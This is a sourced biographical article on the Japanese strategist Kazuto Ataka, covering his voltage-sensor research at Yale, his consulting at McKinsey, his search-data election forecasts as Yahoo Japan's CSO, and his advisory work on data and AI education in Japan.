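# Kazuto Ataka: a career from neuroscience and McKinsey to Yahoo Japan and Keio University

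## His career in outline and his research at Yale

Kazuto Ataka (安宅和人) is a Japanese strategist, professor and author. He trained in biochemistry at the University of Tokyo and in neuroscience at Yale. He worked for about eleven years in the Tokyo office of McKinsey & Company, a management consultancy, and then spent a decade as Chief Strategy Officer (CSO) of Yahoo Japan, an internet company separate from the American Yahoo. He now teaches at Keio University's Shonan Fujisawa Campus (Keio SFC) and is a senior strategist at LY Corporation, formed when Yahoo Japan, the messaging company LINE and their parent, Z Holdings, merged in October 2023.

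| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Master's degree, University of Tokyo; joins McKinsey |
| 1997 | Enters Yale's Interdepartmental Neuroscience Program |
| Spring 2001 | Doctorate in neuroscience, then a short postdoctoral post |
| End of 2001 | Returns to Japan and to McKinsey |
| September 2008 | Moves to Yahoo Japan |
| July 2012 | Becomes CSO of Yahoo Japan |
| By 2016 | Project professor at Keio, alongside the Yahoo post |
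| By March 2023 | Professor at Keio SFC and senior strategist at Z Holdings |
| July 2026 | Professor at Keio SFC and senior strategist at LY Corporation |

The evidence for this career comes from scientific papers, company records, university and government documents, and his own books, which are not equally reliable. Most of the dates above come from short biographies. The fullest accompanies a dialogue between Ataka and the Hitachi researcher Kazuo Yano, Ataka and Yano (2016), *生命に学び，人に寄り添うAI* ("AI that learns from life and stays close to people"). The profile *Ataka Kazuto* on the site nippon.com gives the same sequence. Ad:tech tokyo's *Kazuto Ataka*, a speaker's note from 2016, also gives it in less detail, calls him by his first name and mentions how many copies his book *Issue-Driven* has sold. Speakers and authors usually supply such notes themselves, so these profiles may all go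 back to one text by Ataka. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

Ataka's four and a half years at McKinsey before Yale and the period from the end of 2001 to September 2008 add up to a little over eleven years, which matches the total that ad:tech tokyo gives. Keio SFC's faculty page, *ATAKA, Kazuto*, lists a PhD in neuroscience from Yale in 2001. One investor database gives 2000, but Keio is the better authority.

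The end of his term as CSO is harder to date. His slides for a government council on 27 December 2021, Ataka (2021), *シン・ニホン* ("New Japan"), still carry the CSO title. Those he showed to an education ministry panel on 24 March 2023, Ataka (2023), *これからの人材育成を考える* ("Thinking about how to develop people from now on"), have him as senior strategist, with Z Holdings as the company. The change falls somewhere between the two. CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*, a profile on the website of the Tokyo arts centre Civic Creative Base Tokyo, credits him with ten years as CSO, which would point to about 2022. (The same profile prints his current employer as "LINE & Yahoo!City", so nobody seems to have proofread it very hard.)

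### From Tokyo to Yale and back

Ataka's master's degree was in biochemistry, according to CCBT, or in "Biophysics and Biochemistry", according to ad:tech tokyo, which are probably two English names for the same course. He went straight from the degree into consulting in 1993 and entered the doctoral programme at Yale after four and a half years in that work.

The profiles list Ataka's moves from consulting to a laboratory and back, but don't give his reasons. The nearest thing to his own account is a 2014 dialogue on the business site Diamond Online with Masahiro Kotosaka, then an associate professor at Keio. It concerns a doctoral programme that half the students leave before the end. According to Keio SFC's summary, the two men discuss how experience from another industry became an asset there. The answer in the headline is that consultants and academics both need the ability to see what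 is essential. This is more relevant to how Ataka got through Yale than to why he went. In another instalment, which Keio SFC (2014) announced in May of that year, they discuss how a new employee can take what senior colleagues teach, "season" it, and build a core of their own.

It seems unlikely that he left research because he had failed as a scientist. If he joined McKinsey in the spring of 1993, when Japanese companies normally take on graduates, he reached Yale in the autumn of 1997. He had his degree by the spring of 2001, in under four years, from a programme that about half of its students dropped out of. He then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher for part of a year.

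Ataka does not seem to have disliked life as a researcher. He kept a blog called "Being between Neuroscience and Marketing", and Global Voices' *Japan* (2008) summarised in English a post in which he was astonished at how productive his American laboratory had been. He wrote that researchers there produced five or six papers a year, yet arrived in the morning and normally left by seven in the evening, while researchers in Japan worked into the early hours until they collapsed. He had "never seen or heard of any lab like this in Japan". Global Voices described him as a "Japanese researcher", although by then, October 2008, he had been at Yahoo Japan for about a month.

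He still thought of himself as a scientist. In the 2016 dialogue he joked that he, a life scientist, was getting biology lessons from Yano, a physicist. He also drew on his training to suggest that the body might be the centre and the nervous system might exist to serve it, since nerve cells with no connection to an input or an output die. When Yano proposed the immune system as a model for AI, Ataka added that immune cells and nerve cells both learn well and carry very similar surface proteins, some found in no other kind of cell.

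According to the biography beside that dialogue, he returned to Japan because he was rejoining McKinsey, so the job and the move were one decision. None of the above explains why he rejoined the firm, so any motive would be a guess.

### A voltage sensor made of protein

His research is much better documented than his reasons, because other scientists have examined it. At Yale, he and Vincent Pieribone, a neuroscientist at the John B. Pierce Laboratory in New Haven, built a fluorescent voltage sensor that they named SPARC ("sodium channel protein-based activity reporting construct"). Their paper, with Ataka as first author, appeared in the *Biophysical Journal* in 2002, after he had returned to consulting.

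A nerve cell signals by letting the voltage across its outer membrane jump by about 100 millivolts (mV) for a few thousandths of a second. This jump is called an action potential, or spike. To understand a circuit, neuroscientists would like to watch the voltage in many known cells at once, which is hard to do with electrodes. *Optimizing Strategies for Developing Genetically Encoded Voltage Indicators* (Kannan, Vasan and Pieribone, 2019), a review from Pieribone's own laboratory, describes the trade-off. A fine glass electrode attached to a single cell records all of its voltage changes, including the small ones that do not lead to a spike, but an experimenter can manage only a handful of cells at a time. An array of electrodes covers several hundred cells, but most contacts pick up several neurons together, so it is hard to tell which one fired.

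Light offered a way around this problem. Researchers already had dyes that respond to voltage, but a protein sensor can be limited to a chosen type of cell, because its DNA can be put into an animal with a genetic switch that turns it on only in those cells. Siegel and Isacoff made this case in 1997 in *A genetically encoded optical probe of membrane voltage*, which introduced the first such sensor, FlaSh. They put a modified green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that glows green under blue light, into a potassium channel. The sensor's brightness changed by at most 5.1%, about as much as with some of the best dyes. FlaSh also stretched its response out in time, which made the signal thirty times easier to detect but makes spikes in quick succession run together.

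Calcium sensors, the main alternative, have a similar difficulty. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a protein that glows when it binds calcium indirectly shows activity. But the calcium lingers, and even GCaMP6f, a fast sensor of a later generation, takes 50 to 75 milliseconds to respond and cannot separate spikes that arrive more than about twenty times a second, according to Kannan and colleagues. It also does not detect when a cell's voltage drops below its resting level, which happens when other cells inhibit it.

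Ataka and Pieribone aimed for speed. They started from the sodium channel of rat skeletal muscle, a large membrane protein that opens when the voltage rises. It consists of four similar domains in a row, connected by loops inside the cell. They used a version of the channel that conducts no current, because a working channel would let in extra sodium and disturb the voltage being measured. They inserted green fluorescent protein into the loop between the second and third domains. A cell that carries the combined gene makes the channel and the fluorescent protein as one molecule.

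Parts of the channel carry electric charge, so a change in voltage pushes them through the membrane. In a normal channel this movement opens the pore. In SPARC no current follows, but the protein still changes shape, which slightly changes the brightness of the fluorescent protein in the loop. A camera or light detector picks up this change. How the movement alters the light is the least certain part of the process. Kannan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody yet knew how this happens even in ArcLight, a later and far more thoroughly studied sensor.

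The main result was that SPARC could detect voltage pulses as short as 2 ms, roughly the length of a spike. Kannan and colleagues put its rise time at under 1 ms and describe it as the first sensor of its kind with fast kinetics. The rise time here is the constant τ of an exponential curve. After a time t, the response to a steady pulse reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its full size. A 2 ms pulse therefore produces 86% of the full response if τ is 1 ms, but only 18% if τ is 10 ms, because the sensor then responds too slowly to follow the spike.

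### The weakness of the signal

The trouble was that the response was small. According to the same review, a 100 mV change altered the fluorescence by less than 0.5%.

A 0.5% change can be detected only if there is enough light. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a detector counts N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Physicists call this shot noise, and no improvement to the camera removes it. A 0.5% signal is 0.005N photons, so it equals the noise when 0.005N = √N, or about 40,000 photons per exposure. A signal five times the noise, which is closer to what one would want for picking out individual spikes, requires a million.

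Fast recording makes this worse because a shorter exposure collects less light. At 2,000 frames a second, collecting 40,000 photons per frame requires 80 million photons a second from one cell. Experimenters can reduce the number needed by repeating the same stimulus and averaging the recordings. With a hundred repeats, 400 photons per frame are enough for the same result. But this works only for events that can be repeated on command, which excludes spontaneous spikes.

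Those calculations also assume that all the light comes from sensors in the cell's outer membrane, the only place a voltage sensor is useful, because that is where the voltage is. Pieribone told The Scientist that SPARC and its two contemporaries, FlaSh and VSFP, did not work well in intact mammalian neurons, because most of the protein stayed in the compartments inside the cell where proteins are made and sorted. The result, he said, was "this huge background fluorescence that's not sensitive to voltage".

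Kannan and colleagues found that less than 5% of the fluorescence from these early sensors was at the outer membrane in cultured human kidney cells and hippocampal neurons. The rest often formed a web-like pattern inside the cell, typical of protein that has got stuck on its way out. If the light from the membrane changes by 0.5% and makes up 5% of the total, the detected light changes by 0.025%, and the break-even point rises from 40,000 photons to 16 million.

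A 2012 Society for Neuroscience course text is harsher still. Citing 2007 work by Baker and colleagues, it says that SPARC, FlaSh and VSFP1 had poor membrane targeting, weak signals and slow kinetics, and were toxic to cells. It adds that no sensor of this type had yet been useful beyond proof-of-principle experiments. The text generalizes too much about SPARC. It describes all three sensors as built from potassium channels, but SPARC is built from a sodium channel, and its kinetics are not slow.

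Pieribone co-wrote the 2019 review that praises SPARC's speed, so he is not a neutral judge of whether his sensor came first. His criticisms are easier to trust because he had no reason to exaggerate the faults of his own invention. The two that mattered most, the small signal and the poor targeting, also appear in the Society for Neuroscience text.

### What later sensors improved

Researchers made progress by replacing whole ion channels with the voltage-sensing part of an enzyme from a sea squirt, *Ciona intestinalis*. This much smaller piece of protein works alone and reaches the membrane far more reliably. Most of the sensors that followed were slow, however, and for some years none matched SPARC's speed.

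Pieribone's laboratory and Thomas Hughes's at Montana State University worked on this problem in 2012. Barnett, Platisa and colleagues (2012), in *A Fluorescent, Genetically-Encoded Voltage Probe Capable of Resolving Action Potentials*, joined the sea squirt sensor to a rearranged green fluorescent protein. They could not predict which join would work, so they tried all ninety combinations of ten attachment points and nine versions of the fluorescent protein. Of these, 55 glowed. They tested 24 for a response to voltage, and nine of those responded little or not at all. The best, ElectricPk, switched on and off in about 2 ms and dimmed by 1.2% for a 100 mV step. In mouse hippocampal neurons, a spike changed its fluorescence by about 0.7%, and trains of spikes were visible without averaging.

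The abstract of that paper describes ElectricPk as ten times faster than any published probe based on a fluorescent protein. However, according to the discussion, SPARC and a probe built on a zebrafish protein had similar speed, but SPARC was less useful because of its low signal and poor targeting. That seems a fair account of where Ataka's sensor stood after ten years. ElectricPk did not greatly improve signal size either, and some of it also got stuck inside the cells.

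ArcLight produced a much larger signal, partly by accident. An unintended mutation in the fluorescent protein raised the response of its parent sensor from 1.3% to 18% per 100 mV, and shortening the link between the two halves of the molecule roughly doubled that. ArcLight is slow, with a fast component of about 10 ms and a slow one of about 50 ms (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2013, *Fluorescent Protein Voltage Probes Derived from ArcLight*), but its signal is large enough to detect single spikes reliably. The ASAP family, which uses a voltage sensor from the chicken, came closer to combining speed with a large signal. The photon counts in the table repeat the shot-noise calculation for each sensor.

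| Sensor | Response time | Signal per 100 mV | Photons at which signal equals shot noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | under 1 ms | under 0.5% | over 40,000 | Kannan and colleagues |
| ElectricPk | about 2 ms | 1.2% | about 7,000 | Barnett and colleagues |
| ASAP1 | 2.9 ms | 23% | about 19 | Kannan and colleagues |
| ASAP2s | 5.2 ms | 38% | about 7 | Kannan and colleagues |
| ArcLight | about 10 and 50 ms | up to 40% | about 6 | Han and colleagues; Kannan and colleagues |

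These figures are for voltage steps that experimenters impose on cells, and real spikes in living tissue produce much smaller signals. ArcLight's signal falls from 40% in kidney cells to 5% for a spike in a cultured neuron and 2% in the olfactory bulb of a live mouse. Even so, ArcLight could show fruit flies' smell neurons responding to different odours in single trials.

Ataka did not co-author the ElectricPk or ArcLight papers. He had been CSO of Yahoo Japan for two months when the ElectricPk paper appeared in September 2012.

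## Consulting at McKinsey and strategy at Yahoo Japan

The most precise dates for Ataka's business career come from an annual report filed on 26 March 2026 by Hottolink, a Tokyo social media marketing company on whose board he sits. The report lists his posts by month. He joined McKinsey in April 1993, left for Yale in September 1997, returned in December 2001 and moved to Yahoo Japan in September 2008. His first period at McKinsey lasted about four years and five months, and his second about six years and nine months. Ataka probably supplied these dates too, but a listed company is accountable for what it files, so its report is better evidence than a speaker's biographical note.

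### Turning brands around

All the known details of Ataka's consulting work concern his second period, after his return in 2001. According to the biography accompanying *Yahoo! JAPAN におけるビッグデータの活用とその舞台裏* ("How Yahoo Japan uses big data, and what goes on behind the scenes"; Ataka, 2015), the abstract of a conference talk, he rebuilt brands and developed products and businesses in fields such as drinks, retail and high technology. Neither this biography nor his other profiles name any clients.

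He did this work in McKinsey's Asia-Pacific consumer goods and marketing practice, a group of consultants from different offices who specialised in that field. ad:tech tokyo calls him "a leadership member" of the group, while the Japanese biography calls him, slightly more modestly, "one of the central members". Neither gives his rank, so his seniority in the firm is unclear.

ad:tech tokyo describes his speciality as turning around businesses and brands through "deep customer insight leveraging behavioral research together with various big data". There is no published case of his to show what this meant in practice, but the general idea is simple enough. A company knows that a brand is losing sales and does not know why. Behavioural research looks at what customers actually do, from first noticing a product to buying it again, because people often can't explain their own choices very well.

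Suppose two drinks have each fallen from 200,000 regular buyers to 100,000. A million people a year still try the first drink, but only 10% of them keep buying it, down from 20%. The second still keeps 20% of those who try it, but only half a million people a year now do. More advertising might save the second drink. For the first, it would mostly lead more people to try the drink and not buy it again, so the company should look at the product or its price. Large data sets, such as till receipts, can show at which step customers are lost. Watching and interviewing a smaller number of people can then suggest why.

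The term "big data" may reflect hindsight. The profile dates from 2016, and few consultants would have used the term before Ataka left McKinsey in 2008.

### The job of chief strategist

At Yahoo Japan, Ataka first ran the chief operating officer's office for about three and a half years. In April 2012 he became an executive officer and head of the business strategy unit, and in July he became chief strategy officer (CSO).

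On his slides for an industry ministry panel in February 2017, Ataka listed his duties as CSO. He was to show how the market was structured and where it was going, choose the focus of the company's overall strategy, and solve management problems that cut across departments. He was also responsible for big data strategy and for advancing large alliances.

Much of this work was advising the people who ran the services, but Ataka also led departments himself. He headed the market insight department, according to the 2015 biography, and also ran the data and research divisions for a time, according to a profile from the education ministry, MEXT (2023). None of these descriptions names a specific alliance, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular deal.

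He had an unusual amount of data to work with. Yahoo Japan ran search, news, question-and-answer, auction and payment services, and in 2015 Ataka put their combined traffic at more than 62 billion page views a month, or about 24,000 a second.

### Forecasting elections from searches

His best documented work at the company is the Yahoo! JAPAN Big Data Report, a series of analyses for the general public. It grew out of a 28 December 2012 blog post on how searches related to that month's Lower House election. The series got its own site in March 2013, which Yahoo Japan announced in *Yahoo! JAPAN、自社のビッグデータを活用し世の中の課題解決を目指す* (2013) ("Yahoo Japan aims to solve society's problems with its own big data"). The first report there looked back at searches and site traffic around the March 2011 earthquake. The company used anonymised records of searches, advertising, shopping, local information and social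 media trends.

The team forecast how many seats each party would win in the Upper House election of July 2013. Its "projection model" got 111 of 121 seats right (92%), according to *Yahoo! JAPANビッグデータレポート 「第47回衆議院議員選挙」議席予測、第一弾を公開* (2014), Yahoo Japan's announcement of its next forecast. In a later review, the team found that turnout affected the number of votes, so in 2014 it took the turnout of the two previous elections into account.

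*Revisiting the Big Data-Driven Forecast of Japan's 24th Upper House Election* (Ataka, 2016) reviews the 2016 forecast and explains the method most clearly. The team first measured attention to each party by the searches related to it between the official start of the campaign and the day before the vote. People also search for parties they would never vote for, so the team adjusted for how readily each party's attention turned into votes. If two parties each attract 10% of the searches, but one converts them at one and a half times the average rate and the other at half the average rate, their expected vote shares are 15% and 5%.

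The forecast depended on six assumptions, which Ataka checked one by one against the result. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was the main governing party, and Komeito was its partner.

| Assumption | What happened in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Attention during the campaign tracks votes | The LDP and the Communists were far from the trend line |
| Each party's conversion rate is stable, with some exceptions | Mostly true, but the opposition Democratic Party did better in the constituencies than expected |
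| The LDP's rate is rising and the Communists' is falling | Right about the direction, wrong about the amount |
| Komeito's vote share moves in a cycle, whatever the attention | Within the usual range in the proportional vote, outside it in the constituencies |
| Attention to each party grows by a predictable amount before polling day | Nearly right, though the Communists gained a little less than expected |
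| The team can rescale attention to the level of an earlier election | About right |

Overall, 91% of the forecast matched the result. Voters in these elections choose both a national party list and a candidate in their own constituency, and most of the errors were in the constituencies. The opposition parties had formed an alliance, and the model was poorly suited to this because it was built on attention to separate parties. In single-seat constituencies, the forecast was accurate where the LDP won but poor where the alliance won. Many of the alliance's wins were also close, so they would have been hard to predict by any method.

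The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds because many seats are safe, and a forecast that gave every single-seat constituency to the LDP would also have been right wherever the LDP won. Ataka's review doesn't compare the search-based forecast with a simple rule of that kind, so it doesn't show how much the searches improved on one. He did write in the 2015 abstract that the 2013 forecast had been better than those of all the major media networks, but he gave no figures for them.

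Sources also disagree about the accuracy of the 2013 forecast. Ataka's review gives 96%, but the company had reported 92%. With 121 seats at stake in both elections, those figures correspond to about 116 and 111 seats, compared with about 110 for the 91% in 2016. The 2016 forecast was therefore either six seats worse than the previous one or only one seat worse. Perhaps Ataka counted differently, since the company's figure is specifically for the projection model. The company's figure seems safer because it comes with the actual seat count.

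The review did produce a new finding about Komeito, that its share of the constituency vote rose almost in a straight line with the number of candidates it ran. Ataka took this as a sign of the party's strong organisation. Some increase is to be expected, since a party can't win constituency votes where it has no candidate, but the nearly straight line suggests that each additional candidate brought in a similar number of votes.

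Ataka was clearly in charge of the project and answered for its mistakes in public, but it is not on record who designed the model, and how much of the work was his own is uncertain. The 2013 announcement does not mention him, and the 2014 one credits the report team. According to the 2015 biography, however, the Big Data Report was one of his responsibilities, and the 2016 review appeared under his name alone, in a slightly reworked version of a report from the company's site.

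### Estimating the state of the economy

The same team used Yahoo Japan's data to estimate a Cabinet Office index of current economic conditions. Ataka wrote in 2015 that the estimates "matched very nicely" with the government's figures, again without giving numbers in the abstract.

He returned to this problem after his time as CSO, in a study with colleagues including Goshi Aoki and Takero Doi. *Unveiling real-time economic insights with search big data* (2023) explains that the Cabinet Office normally publishes its indexes of business conditions two months late. Search data is available much sooner, so the researchers used it for "nowcasting", or estimating the present value of an index before the official one exists. Their results for one index run from April 2019 to March 2021, and they compared the kinds of search that were useful before COVID-19 with those useful during it. This period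 was a good test of the method because a two-month delay matters most when the economy is changing quickly.

Ataka's role is easier to identify in this study than in the election forecasts, because the publisher, KeAi, lists him as the contact author, with a Keio address. Yahoo Japan was still involved, since the study used its resources.

### From CSO to senior strategist

Ataka was still CSO after April 2014, when one of his executive posts ended according to Zonebourse, an investor database. nippon.com's *Ataka Kazuto*, which accompanies an article from November 2014, lists him as CSO. He signed the election review with that title in November 2016, and used it on government slides in February 2017 and December 2021.

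The database may have recorded Ataka's rank as an executive officer rather than his job as CSO. Its entry begins in April 2012, when he became an executive officer, three months before he became CSO. He may have given up that rank in 2014 and stayed on as CSO. The database's label for the post, "Corporate Officer/Principal", is little help in confirming this, because the database uses the same label for his professorship at Keio.

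Ataka became senior strategist at Z Holdings in April 2022, according to Hottolink's table, and MEXT gives the same year. Neither gives a separate end date for his post as CSO, but the new title evidently replaced the old one. He would then have been CSO from July 2012 to April 2022, or nine years and nine months, which is close to the "ten years" in CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*.

Ataka has worked for the same group since 2008, although changes in its company names can make it look as if he moved more often. In October 2019 the listed company Yahoo Japan renamed itself Z Holdings and put its internet business into a subsidiary, which took over the Yahoo Japan name. The merger of October 2023 involved five companies, according to LY Corporation (2024). The new company is called LINEヤフー in Japanese, which is why some English profiles have "LINE Yahoo".

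Ataka kept his title after the merger. Hottolink's table lists him as senior strategist at LY Corporation from October 2023 and marks the post as current as of March 2026. CCBT's profile, last updated in July 2026, gives the same title.

### The board of Hottolink

Ataka has been an outside director of Hottolink since March 2017. Zonebourse gives the date as 30 March, which fits the company's own table. Hottolink helps businesses market themselves on social media and also sells data. The company chose him for his knowledge of strategy at internet companies and, in particular, of how to make a business out of big data.

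An outside director's job is to supervise the executives and question their decisions without being part of the management. At Hottolink, outside directors hear the results of internal audits at board meetings, exchange information with the company's auditors and give their opinions. The annual report records one meeting of the committee on nominations and pay. Ataka also took part in that meeting, which dealt with directors' pay and the make-up of the next board.

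Hottolink pays its outside directors a fixed fee, with no bonus or shares, so that their income does not depend on results they are supposed to judge. Ataka owns 3,500 shares, about 0.02% of the company, and Hottolink reports no other personal, financial or business ties with him.

Hottolink lost ¥1.79 billion in 2025 on sales of ¥3.65 billion, after a loss of ¥565 million the year before. Most of the 2025 loss came from a ¥1.57 billion write-down of assets. The company also spent ¥616 million on cryptocurrency in 2025. The filing does not record how Ataka or anyone else voted on that purchase.

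Hottolink's directors serve terms of about a year, and the company nominated Ataka again for the shareholders' meeting of 27 March 2026. Its business plan of the same date lists him as a director. The plan also lists Shimazaki, a new candidate who needed the shareholders' approval at that meeting, so the list appears to show the board they elected. If so, Ataka's term should run until the annual meeting in spring 2027.

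Ataka seems to have no seat on any company's board other than Hottolink's. Hottolink's table shows no others for him, although it lists several for his fellow outside director Shigeru Shiina. The table does leave out A Worthy Tomorrow, the association Ataka heads, but it would be strange to omit another company directorship.

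## Keio professor and government adviser

Ataka started at Keio while he was still in charge of strategy at Yahoo Japan. By 2016 he was a project professor, usually a fixed-term post, in the Graduate School of Media and Governance. He later became a professor in the Faculty of Environment and Information Studies, on the same campus. An investor database dates that change to September 2018, but the faculty's profile and a second Keio profile, both titled *Ataka Kazuto*, give no starting date. He had joined the faculty by December 2021, when he put its name on the title slide of a government presentation.

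Ataka seems to have taught at the campus before 2018. A slide about thinking in words that he used in March 2023 credits a co-author, Shinji Hara, and still has the footer "171004 SFC2-2", which looks like a date, 4 October 2017, and a class number.

Keio lists his fields as data science and data-driven thinking, strategy building, and new product development, which closely match his work at McKinsey and Yahoo Japan. Neither profile lists his courses. He sits on the committee of the graduate school where he began.

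Ataka continued his company work while he was a professor, and company staff helped with his public work. An office at Z Holdings prepared several of the March 2023 slides, including a chart of the growing number of people involved with AI and an analysis of political bots. This was convenient for Ataka, but it also meant the education ministry was partly hearing from an internet company.

### The three skills of a data scientist

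Ataka is a founding director of the Japan DataScientist Society and chairs its Skill Definition Committee, according to CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*. "Data scientist" can mean anything from a statistician to someone who looks after databases, so an employer and an applicant may have different jobs in mind. In a press release of December 2014, the Society divided the work into three skill areas, which Ataka was still presenting to the education ministry more than eight years later:

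- Business: understanding the background to a problem, putting the problem in order and solving it.
- Data science: understanding and using statistics, information processing and AI.
- Data engineering: getting the data science into a usable form, then building and running it.

At a symposium in November 2022, the committee applied this scheme to real job advertisements. One was from Tesla, which wanted a data scientist to plan its network of distribution centres for spare parts. The business skills included coaching colleagues and turning numbers into advice that people would act on. The data science skills included queueing theory, simulation and long-range forecasting. The engineering skills included programming in languages such as Java and Python, and querying databases with SQL. Someone who could forecast demand would be of little use in this job without also being able to get the sales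 records out of the database and persuade managers to act on the forecast.

The Society's skills checklist breaks the three areas into specific abilities and grades them by level, from trainee to someone who can work alone to someone who can lead a team. People can tick off the abilities they have and see which they lack. Ataka's presentations do not include the number of employers that use it.

Ataka concluded from job advertisements like Tesla's that people in most occupations will become data professionals with knowledge of a particular field. The two Tesla advertisements he showed in detail were both for data scientists, so they are weak evidence of how nurses or sales staff will work.

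His committee was discussing generative AI by 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ataka argued there that GPT-4 had changed what it means to be "T-shaped", a term managers often use to praise people who know a little about many things and a lot about one. He said machines were now so capable that people would have to study "terribly hard" or else follow the machines' instructions.

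In December 2021, Ataka's own list of basic data and AI literacy consisted of analysis, statistics, and the basics of information science and data engineering. By March 2023 he had added linear algebra, calculus and prompt engineering, the skill of giving an AI model good instructions.

### Seats on government panels

In March 2023, Ataka showed the education ministry a list of his main recent public work. These are the government seats most relevant to AI, data, research and education:

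| Panel | His role | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Council on human-centric AI principles | Member | Principles issued in 2019 |
| New AI strategy review | Member | By March 2023 |
| Review of the accreditation scheme for courses in mathematics, data science and AI | Vice-chair | By March 2023 |
| Committee on strengthening university teaching of mathematics and data science | Member | By March 2023 |
| Council for the Creation of Future Education | Member | Presented in December 2021 |
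| Expert panel on world-class research universities | Member | By March 2023 |
| Future vision team, working group on digital and disaster-prevention technology | Chair | By March 2023 |
| Working group on the My Number identity system and public digital infrastructure | Member | By March 2023 |

The list is Ataka's own and gives no appointment dates, so the safest date for most of his appointments is March 2023 or earlier. He chaired only one of these bodies, the future vision team, and was an ordinary member of those on AI principles and AI strategy.

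He also spoke to bodies of which he does not claim to be a member. His slides cite material he gave to an industry ministry committee in January 2016, a working group on education reform in November 2018 and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team in February 2023. He often reused slides between these audiences, so his later talks did not always contain new arguments.

The AI principles are the best-known product of these panels. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide to the country's AI law, lists human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability as the three fundamental concepts. It also lists seven principles, which cover human-centric AI, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency.

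The government's Council for the Promotion of Integrated Innovation Strategy issued the principles, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026) ("Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025"). The institute still listed them first among national AI principles and strategies in March 2026. Their influence has come mainly through later documents. For example, the government's AI Guidelines for Business cite them, as Legal 500 notes. The principle on education and literacy fits what Ataka was arguing elsewhere, but that doesn't show he wrote it.

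He had a more senior role in the accreditation scheme, through which the state recognises university programmes that teach mathematics, data science and AI. In 2021 Ataka showed an education ministry plan to give every student in higher education basic literacy in these subjects. By then he and the ministry evidently wanted the same thing, and it is hard to tell how much of that was his doing.

### Who should learn about data and AI

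On 27 December 2021, Ataka told the Council for the Creation of Future Education that the coming competition is between people who learn only from their own experience and that of people around them, and people who use computers to learn from all the data they can get. He said people misunderstand it as a competition between humans and AI. He had made the same argument in his 2016 dialogue with Kazuo Yano, and he repeated it to the education ministry's curriculum panel on 24 March 2023.

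If he is right, leaving data and AI to specialists puts everyone else at a disadvantage. He therefore wanted all students, from primary school to university and in both the arts and the sciences, to learn basic skills. Above that level, he wanted experts who develop AI or use it to change other fields, and above them a smaller group of researchers with doctorates. Engineers and middle managers would take six months to a year off every 10 to 15 years to update their skills.

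Ataka accepted that Japanese pupils score highly in mathematics up to the age of about 15, but said that few of them like the subject and that more than half stop studying mathematics and science in the second year of high school. Japan ranked near the bottom for enjoyment in the 2015 international survey he used. In 2023 he also claimed, without giving a source, that the median high school student has the arithmetic skills of a ten-year-old.

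Ataka used an example to show why the mathematics matters. Two quantities start at 1, and one grows by 1 a day while the other grows by 10% a day. On day 30 the first is at 30 and the second is at 15.9, but on day 90 the first is at 90 and the second is at 4,830. People who expect everything to grow like the first quantity will be slow to react to an epidemic.

COVID-19 also gave him an example of why pupils need to think in ratios. New infections in Tokyo peaked in the summer of 2022 at about seven times the level of the summer before, but new severe cases peaked at about a quarter of the earlier level. The share of infections that became severe had therefore fallen to about 1/(7 × 4), or roughly one thirtieth. Someone who followed only the case numbers would have thought that things were seven times worse. (The calculation is rough, since it assumes that testing caught a similar share of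 infections in both years.)

To make room for this, he would cut back on calculation drills and copying out characters. He would make linear algebra, calculus and statistics compulsory for everyone, and have pupils collect data from their surroundings and look for patterns. He told the ministry that revising the curriculum once every ten years was hopeless and that it needed a thorough review at least every three. He called the government's programme for school computing absurd as it stood, because a connection of 2 megabits a second per pupil was far too slow. He wanted 100, or at least several tens.

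One of his proposals fits poorly with the others. In both presentations he suggested that people with no "self", apparently meaning no will or aspirations of their own, should not be able to go on to high school or beyond. He was thinking particularly of future leaders. He does not explain in the slides how a school would test for this, and a 15-year-old who hasn't yet found an aspiration may especially need more education.

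### The cost

In 2021 Ataka estimated that changing Japan's future would cost about ¥3.2 trillion a year. The money would pay for much more than AI lessons. Equipping 30,000 schools at ¥15 million each would cost ¥450 billion, and grants of ¥5 million a year for 75,000 doctoral students would cost another ¥375 billion. He also wanted ¥200 billion for researchers' pay. The largest item, at ¥1.2 trillion, was a pension fund that would save ¥5,000 a month for every young person from birth. The items on his slide add up to nearly ¥3.4 trillion, but he rounded the first group down to ¥2 trillion.

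He based his case for the university money on comparisons with the United States. In 2015 Stanford spent about $331,000 per student and the University of Tokyo about $84,000. Full professors at three top American universities earned ¥22.3 million on average, twice as much as full professors at three top Japanese universities.

The difference was even larger for doctoral students. In 2017 Yale covered $71,250 a year in fees and living costs for each doctoral student, while one at Tokyo without a fellowship had to pay about ¥3.4 million. Ataka, who took his own doctorate at Yale, called Japan the only major country where getting a PhD costs money. But his slide compares only two universities, one of them among the richest in the world, so it cannot support a claim about every major country.

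As evidence of the return on this spending, he cited a 2015 review by the economist Masayuki Morikawa. It estimated that raising academic achievement to the top level in the world would add 0.6% of extra growth a year, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% from cutting corporation tax by ten percentage points. This supports spending on education in general, but it doesn't show that data and AI skills would produce that gain. Japan's pupils also already score well, so they may have less room to improve than the estimate assumes.

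### Generative AI and its risks

In March 2023, Ataka told the education ministry that the "singularity" was "probably" here. He took the term from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses it for the moment when humans go beyond their biological limits through technology. Ataka had just presented a Google finding that some abilities of language models appear abruptly once the models pass a certain size. The finding is striking, but a sudden jump in test scores falls far short of the change Kurzweil describes.

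Ataka expected that in large organisations, the functions between the people who deal with the market and the people who make things would shrink quickly. He expected interpersonal skills to matter more, along with the ability to create products and to judge what is right. This complicates his idea of a contest between people who use AI and people who don't, since someone in one of those shrinking functions could use AI very well and still lose their job.

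Ataka argued that pupils would still need a broad education even if a machine could answer their questions, because people without one cannot spot the machine's mistakes. He thought that quick, correct answers to set questions would lose most of their value, so schools should teach pupils to ask good questions and to doubt the answers. Pupils would also need to know what they want and be able to put it into words.

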